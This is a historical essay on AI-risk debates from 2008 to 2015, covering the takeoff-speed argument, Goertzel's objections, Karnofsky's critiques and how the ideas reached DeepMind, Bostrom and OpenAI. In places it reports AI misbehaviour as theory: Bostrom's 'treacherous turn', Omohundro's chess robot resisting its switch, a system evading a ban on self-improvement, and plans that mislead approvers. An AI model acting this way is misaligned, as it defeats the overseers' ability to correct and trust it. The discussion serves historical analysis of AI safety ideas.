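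Yudkowsky said the combustion case was roughly Hanson's view, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed this. He still favoured the explosion case but treated the size of the returns as an open problem. He wanted each side to write down a curve and say which historical facts would prove it wrong.

This was a clear improvement on the 2008 debate, which had turned on whether AI is more like farming or more like the first human brains. There is no agreed way to answer that question, but people can try to measure how much doubling the research effort improves the result. He had hardly any measurements from AI research itself, though, so his case still depended on evidence from brains, chess programs and chips.

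### The takeoff claims after deep learning

In 2008 Yudkowsky described a possible path that would count somewhat against his position. On this path, researchers with only partial understanding build an AI that is good at many tasks but bad at modifying itself, then use huge amounts of hardware to improve it smoothly, perhaps to average human ability. This describes fairly well how companies developed large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. They trained each generation on more text with more computing power, and engineers did most of the improving.

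Language models also support Hanson's emphasis on content, since much of their ability comes from absorbing a vast amount of human writing. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than in the picture he defended against Hanson. According to AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, he now thinks people's ordinary improvements to AI may cause leaps large enough to make self-improvement unnecessary. His forecast of danger now depends less on the 2008 argument, but he has given up much of what was distinctive about that argument.

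Hanson's forecast had its own failures. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has progressed much faster than brain uploading, which makes Hanson's expectation that AIs would start as emulations look less likely. Modern models are also more general than the specialist AIs that Yudkowsky took Hanson to be predicting, each competent only in the field it was built for.

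J. Storrs Hall was closer to being right than either of them on one point. Commenting on a post by Muehlhauser (2016), he recalled arguing in *Beyond AI* that AI would start to work, and attract money and talent, long before any AI could take off by improving itself. This happened, and a takeover by a forgotten project in a basement is now harder to imagine, because the leading systems need enormous data centres and several companies have built models of broadly similar ability.

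In Yudkowsky's explosion scenario, the AI solves protein structure prediction, which means working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, only after it has used up the easy ways to improve itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved this problem for single proteins in 2020, although it was a specialised program that was neither superintelligent nor able to redesign itself.

#### Is the loop closing?

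None of this refutes Yudkowsky's central claim, because he expected the fastest growth to begin only when an AI could do AI research about as well as people. Years of steady progress before that point would fit both his theory and Hanson's. The most relevant evidence is therefore what happens when AI systems help build their successors.

In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and repeatedly improve programs. It found a faster way to do a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, including the kind of model on which AlphaEvolve itself ran. The company said this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This is a real feedback loop, but it would take about seventy savings of that size to halve the training time, and each might be harder to find than the last.

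AI systems have become much more capable at research since then, so this figure is a poor guide to the strength of the loop by the end of 2026. AI companies' estimates of how much research their AI does are more relevant, but they are easy to misread. If AI does half the work on a project instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the project goes twice as fast. If AI does 90%, it goes ten times as fast, and if AI does 99%, a hundred times as fast.

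This arithmetic helps both sides. It explains how AI could do a large share of research without causing an explosion, as Hanson would expect. It also means that automating the last few per cent of research matters far more than automating the first fifty, so progress could accelerate sharply just as people were getting used to gradual change. Any step that AI cannot speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run on a limited supply of chips, would prevent this. The evidence so far favours Hanson on how AI developed up to roughly human ability in many tasks. It does not yet show whose view is right about what comes after, and the companies are now trying to find out by automating their own research.

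### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Hanson doubted, as an economist, that one project could win. Goertzel, who was trying to build AGI himself, objected to the Singularity Institute's claim that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very likely cause human extinction. He called this claim the "Scary Idea" in an October 2010 blog post titled "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)".

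Goertzel said he could not find a careful written argument for this, so he reconstructed one from the institute's writings and his conversations with its staff. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably soon develop others that had little room for us.
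3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless a hard takeoff starts from a provably Friendly AI, it will very probably produce one that does not respect people's right to exist.

He found the first premise reasonably plausible but was not convinced. He thought great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds, though he was no more certain of this than of the opposite. In any case, nobody proposes to pick a mind at random, so the premise matters only if designers have very little control over what they build.

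He rejected the second premise more firmly. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed greatly over history and differ between cultures, and he expected them to go on changing alongside AI. But all of the past variation arose among people with the same kind of brain. In his 2009 essay "Value is Fragile", Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that shared every human value except our dislike of boredom. It might fill the future with a single perfect experience, repeated for ever. The example shows that a small omission could be disastrous if an extremely powerful AI pursued the remaining values without limit, but not how likely engineers are to make such an omission.

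Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff was possible, but thought it very unlikely until an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He expected AGI to approach that level gradually, so people would have time to see what they were dealing with. He did not know whether the last premise was true, and thought the chance of a good outcome would depend on many features of the AI that nobody had studied yet.

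These answers do more to reduce confidence in predictions of extinction than to show that AGI is safe. If the institute put the chance of extinction at 90% and Goertzel persuaded it that nobody could tell, a sensible person might still say 20%. That drop would hardly justify continuing to build AGI, but it would be a good reason to question the institute's belief that only its own approach could help.

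#### Can anyone prove that an AI is safe?

Goertzel doubted that provable safety was achievable. Mathematicians prove things about idealised computers, but a real AI runs on physical machines in a world that physics describes only approximately. A proof would also require a precise definition of "friendly". In its 2010 paper, the institute had already limited its promise to what an AI would try to do, so some of his objection applied to a stronger claim than the institute was making, but the difficulty of defining a good goal remained.

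A Less Wrong reader later made a similar point by comparing Friendly AI with cryptography. Cryptographers have spent decades learning to prove that their systems are secure, yet some of their published proofs still contain mistakes or rely on a definition of security that misses a real attack. An AI's designers would have a vaguer definition to work from and might get only one attempt.

Goertzel proposed learning from experience instead. Researchers would build simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers, game characters and household robots, study how they behaved, and develop a theory of AI ethics from the results before people decided whether to build a superhuman system. This would have given researchers far better evidence than they had in 2010. However, a system may behave well only while it is weak, as the chess robot illustrates. Experiments could still be very useful if researchers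 learned to see why a system behaved well, not only that it did.

#### The missing argument

Goertzel's most embarrassing charge was that the institute had never set out its case formally and systematically. He illustrated it with an imaginary conversation in which a supporter of the institute tells him that his AGI will almost surely kill everyone. When Goertzel asks why, the supporter says the argument is complex but that he would understand it if he read Less Wrong. Goertzel says he has read it and asks whether anybody has presented the argument in that way, and the supporter says nobody has had time.

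The charge was partly unfair, because Yudkowsky's chapter, Omohundro's paper and the institute's short 2010 paper were all in print. But those works mostly argued that disaster was a serious danger, and none carefully derived the much stronger conclusion that it was almost certain without a proof of safety.

Michael Anissimov, who handled the institute's publicity, defended its position on his blog, and readers of Less Wrong debated the essay in hundreds of comments. One reader gave a brief version of the argument, beginning with the claim that any AI as smart as a person will improve itself if it can, and warned that most people would reject a premise because of cognitive biases. That was a poor reply to Goertzel, who had explained why he rejected certain premises, and treating disagreement as a symptom of bias before hearing it makes it very hard to discover a mistake.

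Muehlhauser and Salamon's 2012 chapter did more to answer the charge. They argued that people tend to underestimate how likely an event is when it can happen in many different ways, and that an intelligence explosion is such an event. They also dropped several assumptions that critics often attacked, including that an intelligent machine must be conscious or run on an ordinary kind of computer. This made the case for Goertzel's third premise easier to examine, though the chapter left most of the work on values to other papers.

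In 2012 Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, published a two-part dialogue with Goertzel. Both thought that AGI could be extremely dangerous and that somebody should study how to make it safe. Muehlhauser relied on the idea that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Goertzel accepted that such minds might be possible, but thought this was little help in predicting which minds people would actually create by teaching an AI in a human environment. No AGI existed on which they could test their views.

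#### The AI Nanny

Goertzel then asked, in articles of 2011 and 2012, whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny" to delay the singularity until people understood it better. The proposal seemed to concede much of the danger. The Nanny would be somewhat but not vastly more intelligent than people, with access to a worldwide surveillance system and control of a large force of robots. It would help to end disease and scarcity, and stop anyone from developing technologies that threatened humanity.

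In his design, it would be strongly inclined not to change its goals, quickly increase its own intelligence, or do anything most people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would listen to thoughtful people who suggested it had misunderstood its instructions. Within 200 years it would have to hand control to a more intelligent AI.

Goertzel presented this as an idea worth discussing, not a finished plan. It addressed a problem that most of the organisations avoided, that one careless group could undo everyone else's caution. But building the Nanny would require most of what Friendly AI requires. Its builders would have to give a superhuman machine the right goals and make sure it kept them, without the proof that Goertzel thought was unavailable. Omohundro had also explained why a capable system might treat a ban on self-improvement as an obstacle to get round. Building a Nanny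 that reliably accepted all those limits for two centuries would therefore require solving much of the problem that it was supposed to give people time to solve.

### GiveWell's assessment

GiveWell recommended charities to donors based on evidence that their work helped people. Several people asked for its opinion of the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky first answered in June 2010. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for donors.

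In comments on the post, supporters argued that saving humanity matters so much that a donation with even a tiny chance of helping does more good than one to an ordinary charity. Karnofsky suspected that this reasoning would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the project or the staff. He compared it with a thought experiment called Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands money and promises an enormous reward. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is big enough, a simple expected-value calculation favours paying.

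Nick Beckstead, a philosophy student who wrote about existential risk, defended the supporters. He compared donating to voting in a close election, where a vote can be worth casting even if it has only a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result. He thought a lifetime of effective donations might plausibly cut the risk of extinction by one in a billion. With about seven billion people alive, that would save seven lives on average, without counting future generations.

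Karnofsky replied that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the probability, but that nobody had any real basis for estimating it in this case. He was right, and this is the weak point of Beckstead's calculation. If the true effect were a thousand times smaller, the same donations would save less than a hundredth of a life, and if the institute's work sped up dangerous AI, the donations would do harm.

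#### The interview of February 2011

In February 2011, Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Visiting Fellows programme, and others from the institute. According to Karnofsky's published notes, the institute spent around $500,000 a year and had received between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, $250,000 of it from Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 and was writing two books on rationality. Vassar was planning a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition, partly to show that the institute's circle was good at reasoning.

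The staff said they had no immediate plans for more money, though a project to build a Friendly AI might later cost several million dollars a year. Karnofsky concluded that they were not asking for a recommendation yet. He still wanted to know whether existing donors should keep giving.

Karnofsky accepted that unfriendly AI could end humanity and that Friendly AI would be enormously beneficial, but he doubted the institute's team. He saw no patents, no successful products and few publications, most of them in philosophy. Many impressive people spoke at the Summit, but few said they believed in the institute's mission. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as supporters, and said Tallinn had spent several days in the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal of the institute's ideas without finding one. Karnofsky thought talking to Tallinn might change his own mind, but suspected that the people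 best placed to rebut the ideas were ignoring the subject.

Karnofsky suggested that a group with rare insight into AI should be able to develop something harmless and useful along the way, such as better speech recognition or translation. The institute's staff replied that publishing knowledge about how to build AI might help someone create a dangerous one first. That worry is legitimate, but it doesn't help outsiders judge a research group, because a group with no insights could say the same thing. The institute agreed with Karnofsky that it needed to prove itself and that nobody should support it because of a Pascal's Mugging.

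#### Tool AI and agent AI

Karnofsky returned to the subject in May 2012 with a long critique on Less Wrong, "Thoughts on the Singularity Institute". He argued that an AI built to maximise even a carefully designed Friendly goal would be extraordinarily dangerous, because a small mistake in the theory could be fatal and nobody would have tested it at full power. He also thought the institute's story needed many things to be true at once: its view of the danger had to be right, a small group had to be able to solve the problem in advance, and the people who eventually built AGI had to be able to use the solution.

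His best-known objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to you but does not drive your car there. An agent would work out the best action and then carry it out. A superintelligent tool could explain how to cure a disease, what else might happen and which alternatives it had considered, and people would decide what to do.

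Yudkowsky replied the following month. He said that tool AI was only one of many proposals for safe AI, so the institute had not been careless in not addressing it before anyone raised it. He also thought it was much less safe than it sounded. A driver can check a route on a map because everyone understands what a road is, but a plan to cure cancer might have thousands of steps that no person could evaluate, so people would have to trust the machine's summary. If the machine searched for plans that people would approve, it might find bad plans that looked good.

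This shows that a tool can be dangerous when its users can't check its advice. It is a weaker objection to tools whose advice people understand well enough to check, and Karnofsky was right that the institute had paid little attention to the large difference between advising and acting. The distinction has been hard to maintain in practice because companies have good commercial reasons to abandon the safer design, a problem that neither side put at the centre of the argument. Language models began mainly as tools that answered questions, but companies soon connected them to browsers, email and programming software because customers wanted the work done and not just described.

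#### What the institute conceded

Much of Karnofsky's critique was about the organisation. He thought it had few endorsements from relevant experts and few ways to find out whether its work was any good. He also thought its staff believed, without much evidence, that they were unusually rational. He counted the 2009 theft against it, and thought that if the staff reasoned as well as they claimed, they would be better at running a small charity.

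Karnofsky's criticism of the institute's competence was the strongest part of his case, and it did not depend on his being right about superintelligence. Donors were paying for competence as well as ideas, and the institute could be right about AI and still be bad at bookkeeping. He later changed his mind about how much donors' money the danger from AI deserved, but that did not require him to withdraw what he had said about the institute in 2012.

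Muehlhauser replied for the institute that July. He defended its view of the risks but accepted much of the criticism of its management and its thin record of achievements. He argued that it had improved a good deal since he arrived, and pointed to its strategic plan, better financial controls and regular progress reports.

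## How the ideas reached donors, laboratories and new institutes, 2010 to 2015

Karnofsky had thought that talking to Jaan Tallinn might change his mind about the Singularity Institute. The two corresponded between 10 May and 24 June 2011, according to Timelines, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first phone call. Karnofsky still published his long critique in May 2012. Within a few years, all three men were funding or doing work to reduce the risk from AI, as were many people who had never attended a Singularity Summit.

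It is hard to say how much of this began with the institute. Some links appear in documents from the time, such as press releases and grant lists. Others depend on what participants remembered years later, when AI risk had become respectable and people could be proud of an early role in it. The rest are inferred from who knew whom.

### Tallinn and Cambridge

Tallinn, who had helped to build Skype, told AI researchers in a talk, evidently in January 2015, that he had come across Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008 and met him in March 2009 at a café in California. They talked for four hours, and Tallinn left convinced that Yudkowsky had a strong argument that AI would not go well by default, even though the Singularity Institute was outside both industry and academia. In an interview that Effective Altruism (2018) published, he said he had been most persuaded by Good's idea of self-improving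 machines, as Yudkowsky explained it on Overcoming Bias.

A December 2010 post on what is now MIRI's blog supports these recollections. In it, the institute announced a $125,000 matching fund from Tallinn and Edwin Evans and quoted Tallinn's reasons for contributing. He expected machines to start steering history this century and thought that people had "only one shot at getting the transition right". He had found no organisation on his side of the planet that took the problem as seriously as the institute did.

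Tallinn credited his work as a programmer for his willingness to listen to people without credentials. He looked for bugs in an argument as he would in a program, whoever had written it. This is a good way to avoid snobbery, but it is a weak test of an informal argument. A program with a hidden mistake usually fails when somebody runs it, and nobody could test the intelligence explosion that way. By 2018 he also took seriously the possibility that deep learning might produce superhuman systems so opaque that they could not understand or rewrite themselves. There would then be no sudden takeoff in a laboratory, but people would still no longer be the best planners on the planet.

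Tallinn's reputation probably did more for the cause than his money. He decided to lend his name to arguments that influential people would otherwise ignore, and in the summer of 2011 he put them to the philosopher Huw Price in a Copenhagen taxi. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalled Tallinn saying that he thought he was as likely to die in an AI accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price already knew about the singularity and Good's argument, but he was impressed to hear this concern from somebody "with their feet so firmly on the ground in the software business".

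Price was about to become a professor at Cambridge, where he knew the cosmologist Martin Rees, who had been warning about technological disasters for years. He introduced Rees to Tallinn. Tallinn gave a public lecture in the city on 1 February 2012, which the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) advertised in *The intelligence stairway* (2012). That November the University of Cambridge announced that the three men were proposing a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The announcement described the chance meeting between Price and Tallinn, so the evidence for this link includes a document from the year after they met as well as both men's memories.

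The Singularity Institute had a part in this, but the university's announcement did not mention the institute, Yudkowsky or the word "singularity". It did describe Good's intelligence explosion and his Cambridge training. Price explained the danger by saying that gorillas are dying out because people control their environment, not because people hate them, which is the same point Omohundro made with his chess robot.

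Price's own argument was that human intelligence, which lets people dominate the world, developed under tight biological limits, such as the size of the birth canal. Machines without those limits might come to do what brains do, much faster and better. He asked doubters at what point between a fish and a person machines would have to stop, and why. This is a good challenge to people who think human-level AI is impossible, but it doesn't help predict when such AI will arrive. He said that he had not seen a strong case for being as gloomy as Tallinn was in the taxi, but saw no good reason for confidence that people would survive the change in reasonable shape.

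Tallinn called the new centre's name "strategically chosen" and joked that its main contribution was an answer to the question "existential risks? says who?" In 2012 the centre consisted of three founders and a list of distinguished advisers, which made it similar to the Lifeboat Foundation. But other academics could take a job on the subject at Cambridge without embarrassment, and the centre later hired researchers.

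In 2014 Tallinn helped to found another organisation, the Future of Life Institute, with the physicist Max Tegmark and three others. The biography accompanying *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2020* (2020) lists Tallinn as a co-founder of both organisations. MIRI's archive of the Singularity Summit lists Tegmark as a past speaker. The Summit may have prompted his interest, or he may have spoken there because he was already interested.

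### DeepMind and the house party

Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had known people around the Singularity Institute for years. He had worked for Goertzel's company Webmind around 2000, and later wrote a doctoral thesis on how to define and measure machine intelligence. In early 2009, when Vassar introduced himself as the institute's president, he cited Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* as an example of the outside research he wanted to support, and mentioned that Legg had won the academic prize of the institute's Canadian branch. In 2011, Legg told a Less Wrong interviewer that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century".

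Legg and Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Summit in San Francisco. They were also looking for money, and accounts of how they got it differ in emphasis. Hassabis told the New York Times that he had spent a year preparing to meet Peter Thiel. At a party at Thiel's house, he talked about the tension between the bishop and the knight in chess, which have the same value but different strengths. According to Business Insider's retelling, Thiel invited the founders back the next day and later invested about $2.25 million.

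According to Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, as retold in millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* (Hagey, 2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind reach Thiel. Yudkowsky could have made the introduction and Hassabis could then have won Thiel over with chess, so the two stories are compatible. But all of this comes from participants and the journalists who interviewed them.

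These accounts are good evidence that the institute's circle gave DeepMind access to its first large investor, but weaker evidence that the institute's ideas persuaded him. According to *Book review*, another review of Mallaby's biography, Thiel liked the investment partly because it was contrarian, and by late 2012 he declined to invest more because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hassabis had been planning his approach for a year, so he might well have reached Thiel or another investor without Yudkowsky's help, though perhaps later and on worse terms.

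Yudkowsky had thus helped to fund a company that aimed to build AGI, although he believed that AGI would probably kill everyone if the Friendly AI problem was not solved. Thiel's investment was nine times the amount the institute raised in its winter appeal a few months later.

#### Investing to be heard

Tallinn hoped that investing in AI companies would give him influence over safety. He recalled approaching Hassabis in early 2011 after hearing him speak at a conference. He later invested in DeepMind and joined its board, and did something similar on a smaller scale with another AI company, Vicarious. He called this "invest-to-be-heard" and said it let him hang around in a startup's kitchen and talk about AI safety to anyone who would listen.

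Jaan Tallinn had a smaller financial role in DeepMind than some writers suggest. Replying to the online post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that his fund had missed the first investment round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1% of the company. A 1% shareholder cannot veto a research project, so his influence depended on whether the founders wanted to listen.

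Tallinn said that DeepMind had been receptive to the worries that he and Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, had raised, and that its help in organising the 2015 conference on AI safety proved it. DeepMind did help, but Legg had been worried about AI before Tallinn invested, so it is hard to say how much difference Tallinn made. When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the founders reportedly asked Google to set up an ethics board, which suggests that they took the subject seriously themselves.

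Tallinn also described the drawback of his strategy. Over lunch, Hassabis once showed him a video in which DeepMind's AI had worked out how to beat the game Breakout by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. Tallinn admired the achievement, but he also thought he was watching a toy version of how an AI disaster might begin, with a sudden, unexpected ability. He had helped to pay for the research that frightened him. Investors like him could defend funding such research only if their advice did more to make the company safer than their money did to speed it up, and nobody could measure either effect.

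### The institute gives up its name

While DeepMind was growing, the Singularity Institute was deciding that its name did more harm than good. In *Suggest alternate names for the Singularity*, a post on Less Wrong, a member of its staff described a potential supporter who sent the institute's summary of its case to an AI researcher. The researcher saw the word "singularity" and replied with a critique of Kurzweil's curves, which the summary did not mention. A friend in Britain avoided the word because people there thought the Kurzweil version was "a bit mental". Explaining how the schools of thought about the singularity differed made things worse, because outsiders saw a doctrinal squabble among people they already thought were cranks.

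Some readers agreed, and one had seen a distinguished academic dismiss the institute because of its name. Others pointed out that the name attracted clever people who were comfortable with strange ideas, and that all the evidence against it was anecdotal. The staff member expected no change within a year.

The change came sooner, because Singularity University (2012) announced in December 2012 that it was buying the Summit, the "Singularity Institute" brand and the web address singularity.org for an undisclosed price, so the institute had to find a new name. The post must have appeared between May and December of that year, because it mentions the Center for Applied Rationality, the separate organisation that took over the institute's training camps, and the institute first announced that name in May. The university's press release credits the institute with founding the Summit in its first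 paragraph, and Kurzweil and Thiel in a later one, which illustrates why the institute wanted to end the confusion.

One reason Muehlhauser gave in the press release was that the meaning of "singularity" had broadened since 2000. In the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), he wrote that after twelve years of building a movement, it was time to say "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research". Most of the money from the sale went into a separate fund for Friendly AI researchers, as MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge* (2012) also told donors.

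The research had already begun on a small scale. In November Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász spent a week on one mathematical problem, partly to learn how large a team should be. They estimated that their result was worth one to three papers. Christiano later led safety research at OpenAI.

On 30 January 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. MIRI (2013) explained that researchers it had consulted felt awkward about working for an organisation with a narrow or "partisan" name, and that universities tend to choose very general names. Its mission stayed the same. The following month, MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) said that the institute's new website, with research and advisers on the front page, reflected the move away from movement-building.

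So documents support three motives: the contract, the confusion with Singularity University and the new focus on research. The wish to escape the word's reputation is easier to see in the Less Wrong post than in the official announcements, which used "broadened" as a polite way of saying that Kurzweil's meaning had prevailed. Timelines reports that the university did not continue the Summit's tradition, and that the later EA Global conferences for effective altruists, some of them run by a former Summit organiser, took on some of its character.

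The word "singularity" eventually came back into favour. In June 2026 Hassabis told an audience at Stanford that people would look back and realise "we were standing in the foothills of the singularity now" (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026).

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the summer of 2014. Bostrom dropped the word "singularity" in the first chapter because of its "techno-utopian connotations", and wrote instead about an intelligence explosion and its dangers.

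Much of the argument was familiar to the institute's supporters, but Bostrom gave parts of it lasting names. He called the claim that intelligence and goals are independent the "orthogonality thesis". He called the moment when an AI becomes strong enough to stop pretending to be harmless the "treacherous turn", as when the chess robot can probably disable its switch.

Bostrom drew on the work of Omohundro and Yudkowsky, as his citations show. But influence ran both ways, because he had been writing about superintelligence since the late 1990s and Yudkowsky had published his main chapter on AI in a book that Bostrom edited.

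The book stated the old argument about takeoff more clearly. Bostrom wrote that the rate at which an AI improves equals the effort going into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If the AI does all the work on itself, so that effort equals its intelligence, *I*, then the speed of its improvement depends on how recalcitrance changes as *I* grows. The table starts with *I* = 1 and a recalcitrance of 2, and gives time in years.

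| As the AI improves, further improvement gets | Rate of improvement | *I* after 1 year | *I* after 1.9 years | Kind of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder, in proportion to *I* | ½ | 1.5 | 1.95 | A straight line |
| Neither harder nor easier | *I*/2 | 1.65 | 2.6 | A steady exponential |
| Easier, in proportion to *I* | *I*²/2 | 2 | 20 | Explosive, without limit as two years approach |

The three cases look much alike after one year but completely different after 1.9 years. This explains how sensible people could see the same early progress and disagree about what would follow. The formula does not settle the disagreement, because nobody in 2014 could measure recalcitrance any better than Yudkowsky could measure *k*. Bostrom still thought that a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one, and that the leading project might gain enough of an advantage to control the world.

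Bostrom divided the possible remedies into limiting what an AI can do, for instance by confining it, and shaping its goals. Like Yudkowsky, he expected limits to fail against a superintelligence in the long run. His book, *Superintelligence*, made the options easier to compare than the institute's papers did, because it set out the weaknesses of each in one place. It was also by an Oxford professor and reached people who would never have read Less Wrong. In August 2014 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes".

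### Stuart Russell and the Puerto Rico conference

The computer scientist Stuart Russell was harder to dismiss as an outsider, because he had written the field's standard textbook with Peter Norvig of Google. According to Timelines, the third edition, which came out in December 2009, was the first to mention the institute's term "Friendly AI" and cite Yudkowsky. Russell began warning the public more than four years later, in 2014, first in an article with Tegmark and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek, and then in a comment on the website Edge.

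Russell argued that an AI given a goal that covers only some of the things people care about will tend to push the others to extremes. Tallinn retold Russell's example of a self-driving car instructed only to arrive as quickly as possible. It arrives with its passengers covered in vomit and the police in pursuit. Telling it to obey the speed limit doesn't help much. On a journey with twenty stops and a limit of 50 kilometres an hour, each stop adds about nine seconds if the car accelerates and brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared. At 8 metres per second squared, which is close to what tyres can manage, each stop adds less than two seconds. Driving this harshly saves about two and a half minutes over the journey, so a car instructed only to minimise travel time will always do it.

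Omohundro's robot ignores the owners of the computers it uses, and the car ignores its passengers' nausea, because their goals leave these things out. The car example doesn't require superhuman intelligence, a machine that rewrites its own code or a prediction of when AGI will arrive, so an engineer could accept the problem and start work on it right away. The claim that the same mistake by a far more capable system could be fatal is a further step, and a listener could accept the first point without it.

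In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, with help from DeepMind, brought AI researchers and people concerned with AI risk together in Puerto Rico. At the meeting, Tallinn urged the safety researchers to write code and formal models, and praised MIRI for doing so. He asked the AI researchers to stop answering every warning by saying that people have always predicted the end of the world. He pointed out that before the first nuclear test the physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had investigated whether a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere, and that nobody thinks of them as doomsday prophets. This was a fair answer to people who dismissed the warnings only because they resembled religion, but researchers on AI risk had nothing comparable to the physicists' calculations of the energy involved.

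An open letter from the conference called for research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people eventually signed it, including Russell, Hassabis, Legg and Musk. Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman also signed, although in 2009 they had reported their panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion. They had not necessarily changed their minds, because the panel had already recommended similar research on verifying complex systems, and the research agenda accompanying the letter quoted the panel's scepticism. A signature is therefore good evidence that someone thought the research worth doing, but not that they feared extinction.

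Within days Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for such research, forty times what the Tallinn–Evans appeal had raised four years earlier. The first round of grants, roughly $7 million, went to 37 projects, most of them at universities. MIRI, which had tried to create the field, received $250,000.

#### Did dropping the word make the difference?

The people who wanted to drop "singularity" could feel vindicated, but AI had also advanced. Deep learning had begun to win image-recognition contests in 2012, and Google had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for DeepMind, so powerful AI seemed less remote. In 2012 the Cambridge centre already had a respectable university, famous names and an announcement that didn't mention "singularity", yet it attracted far less money and far fewer signatures than came in 2015. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that progress in AI mattered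 at least as much as better presentation.

Who made the argument and what he asked for probably mattered more than the change in wording. Researchers heard the argument from someone whose textbook they had used, and he asked them to do something they knew how to do. But these changes also made the public case vaguer about the institute's most alarming claims. Someone could support "beneficial AI" while thinking that superintelligence was centuries away, or that the main danger was biased algorithms.

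### Karnofsky becomes a funder

Karnofsky's new views appeared first in his grants. GiveWell's work on large, uncertain causes had grown into Open Philanthropy, a partnership with the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2015 Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to Musk's first round of grants. That year Muehlhauser, who had written the institute's reply to Karnofsky's critique, left MIRI to work for him.

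In 2016 Karnofsky published his reasons. He now thought there was at least a 10% chance that within twenty years AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution had. He had once expected the right experts to give him good reasons to dismiss the danger, but he had heard none after years of conversations and the public argument that followed Bostrom's book. He also described the people around AI safety and effective altruism more favourably than he had in 2012.

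Karnofsky's failure to find a rebuttal is reasonable evidence, because he had looked for one and would have been pleased to find it. It is not conclusive, since many experts who thought the idea silly had never spent time on a careful reply. Several of his advisers, including Amodei, were also friends who shared the concern. Karnofsky was already interested in the idea before his 2011 phone call with Tallinn, and in his published account he gives more weight to later conversations.

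Karnofsky did not take back his judgement of the Singularity Institute. When Open Philanthropy first recommended a grant to MIRI, it said the organisation had moved from writing for the public and co-hosting the Summit to highly theoretical research. It had serious reservations about that research but still gave $500,000. By July 2022 its grants to MIRI had passed $14.7 million, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, nearly thirty times the institute's annual spending when Karnofsky first interviewed its staff.

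### OpenAI

Sam Altman, then the president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He recommended Bostrom's book. In a second post he thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser, among others, for reading his drafts. The posts show that Altman knew the argument and was discussing it with people close to the institute ten months before OpenAI existed.

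In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk to suggest a sort of Manhattan Project for AI. He did not think anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, so he wanted somebody other than Google to get there first. The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. In December 2015 Altman, Musk and a group of researchers launched OpenAI as a nonprofit, with $1 billion pledged by backers including Peter Thiel. They wrote in their announcement that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI could benefit society, or how much damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly".

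Altman went further in a 2023 tweet, calling Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI, a remark repeated in The Spectator's *The end is nigh*. This is a participant's recollection, and not an innocent one, since in the same tweet he said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, which he must have known Yudkowsky would hate to hear. The documents of 2015 support a more modest claim. In them, Altman himself mentions Bostrom's book and the fear of Google, and Yudkowsky's influence came largely through people who had read him.

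Altman's plan in the email resembled Yudkowsky's hope in 2004 of finishing a safe AI before anyone careless could build a dangerous one, but Altman had far more money and did not plan to wait for a theory of how to make the AI safe. People have a reason to start another AI project if they believe that AGI is coming, that the first project may decide the future and that the current leader cannot be trusted. Yudkowsky had argued for the first two beliefs for years. Google's purchase of DeepMind, which had raised money with the help of an introduction he made, gave people a reason to hold the third.

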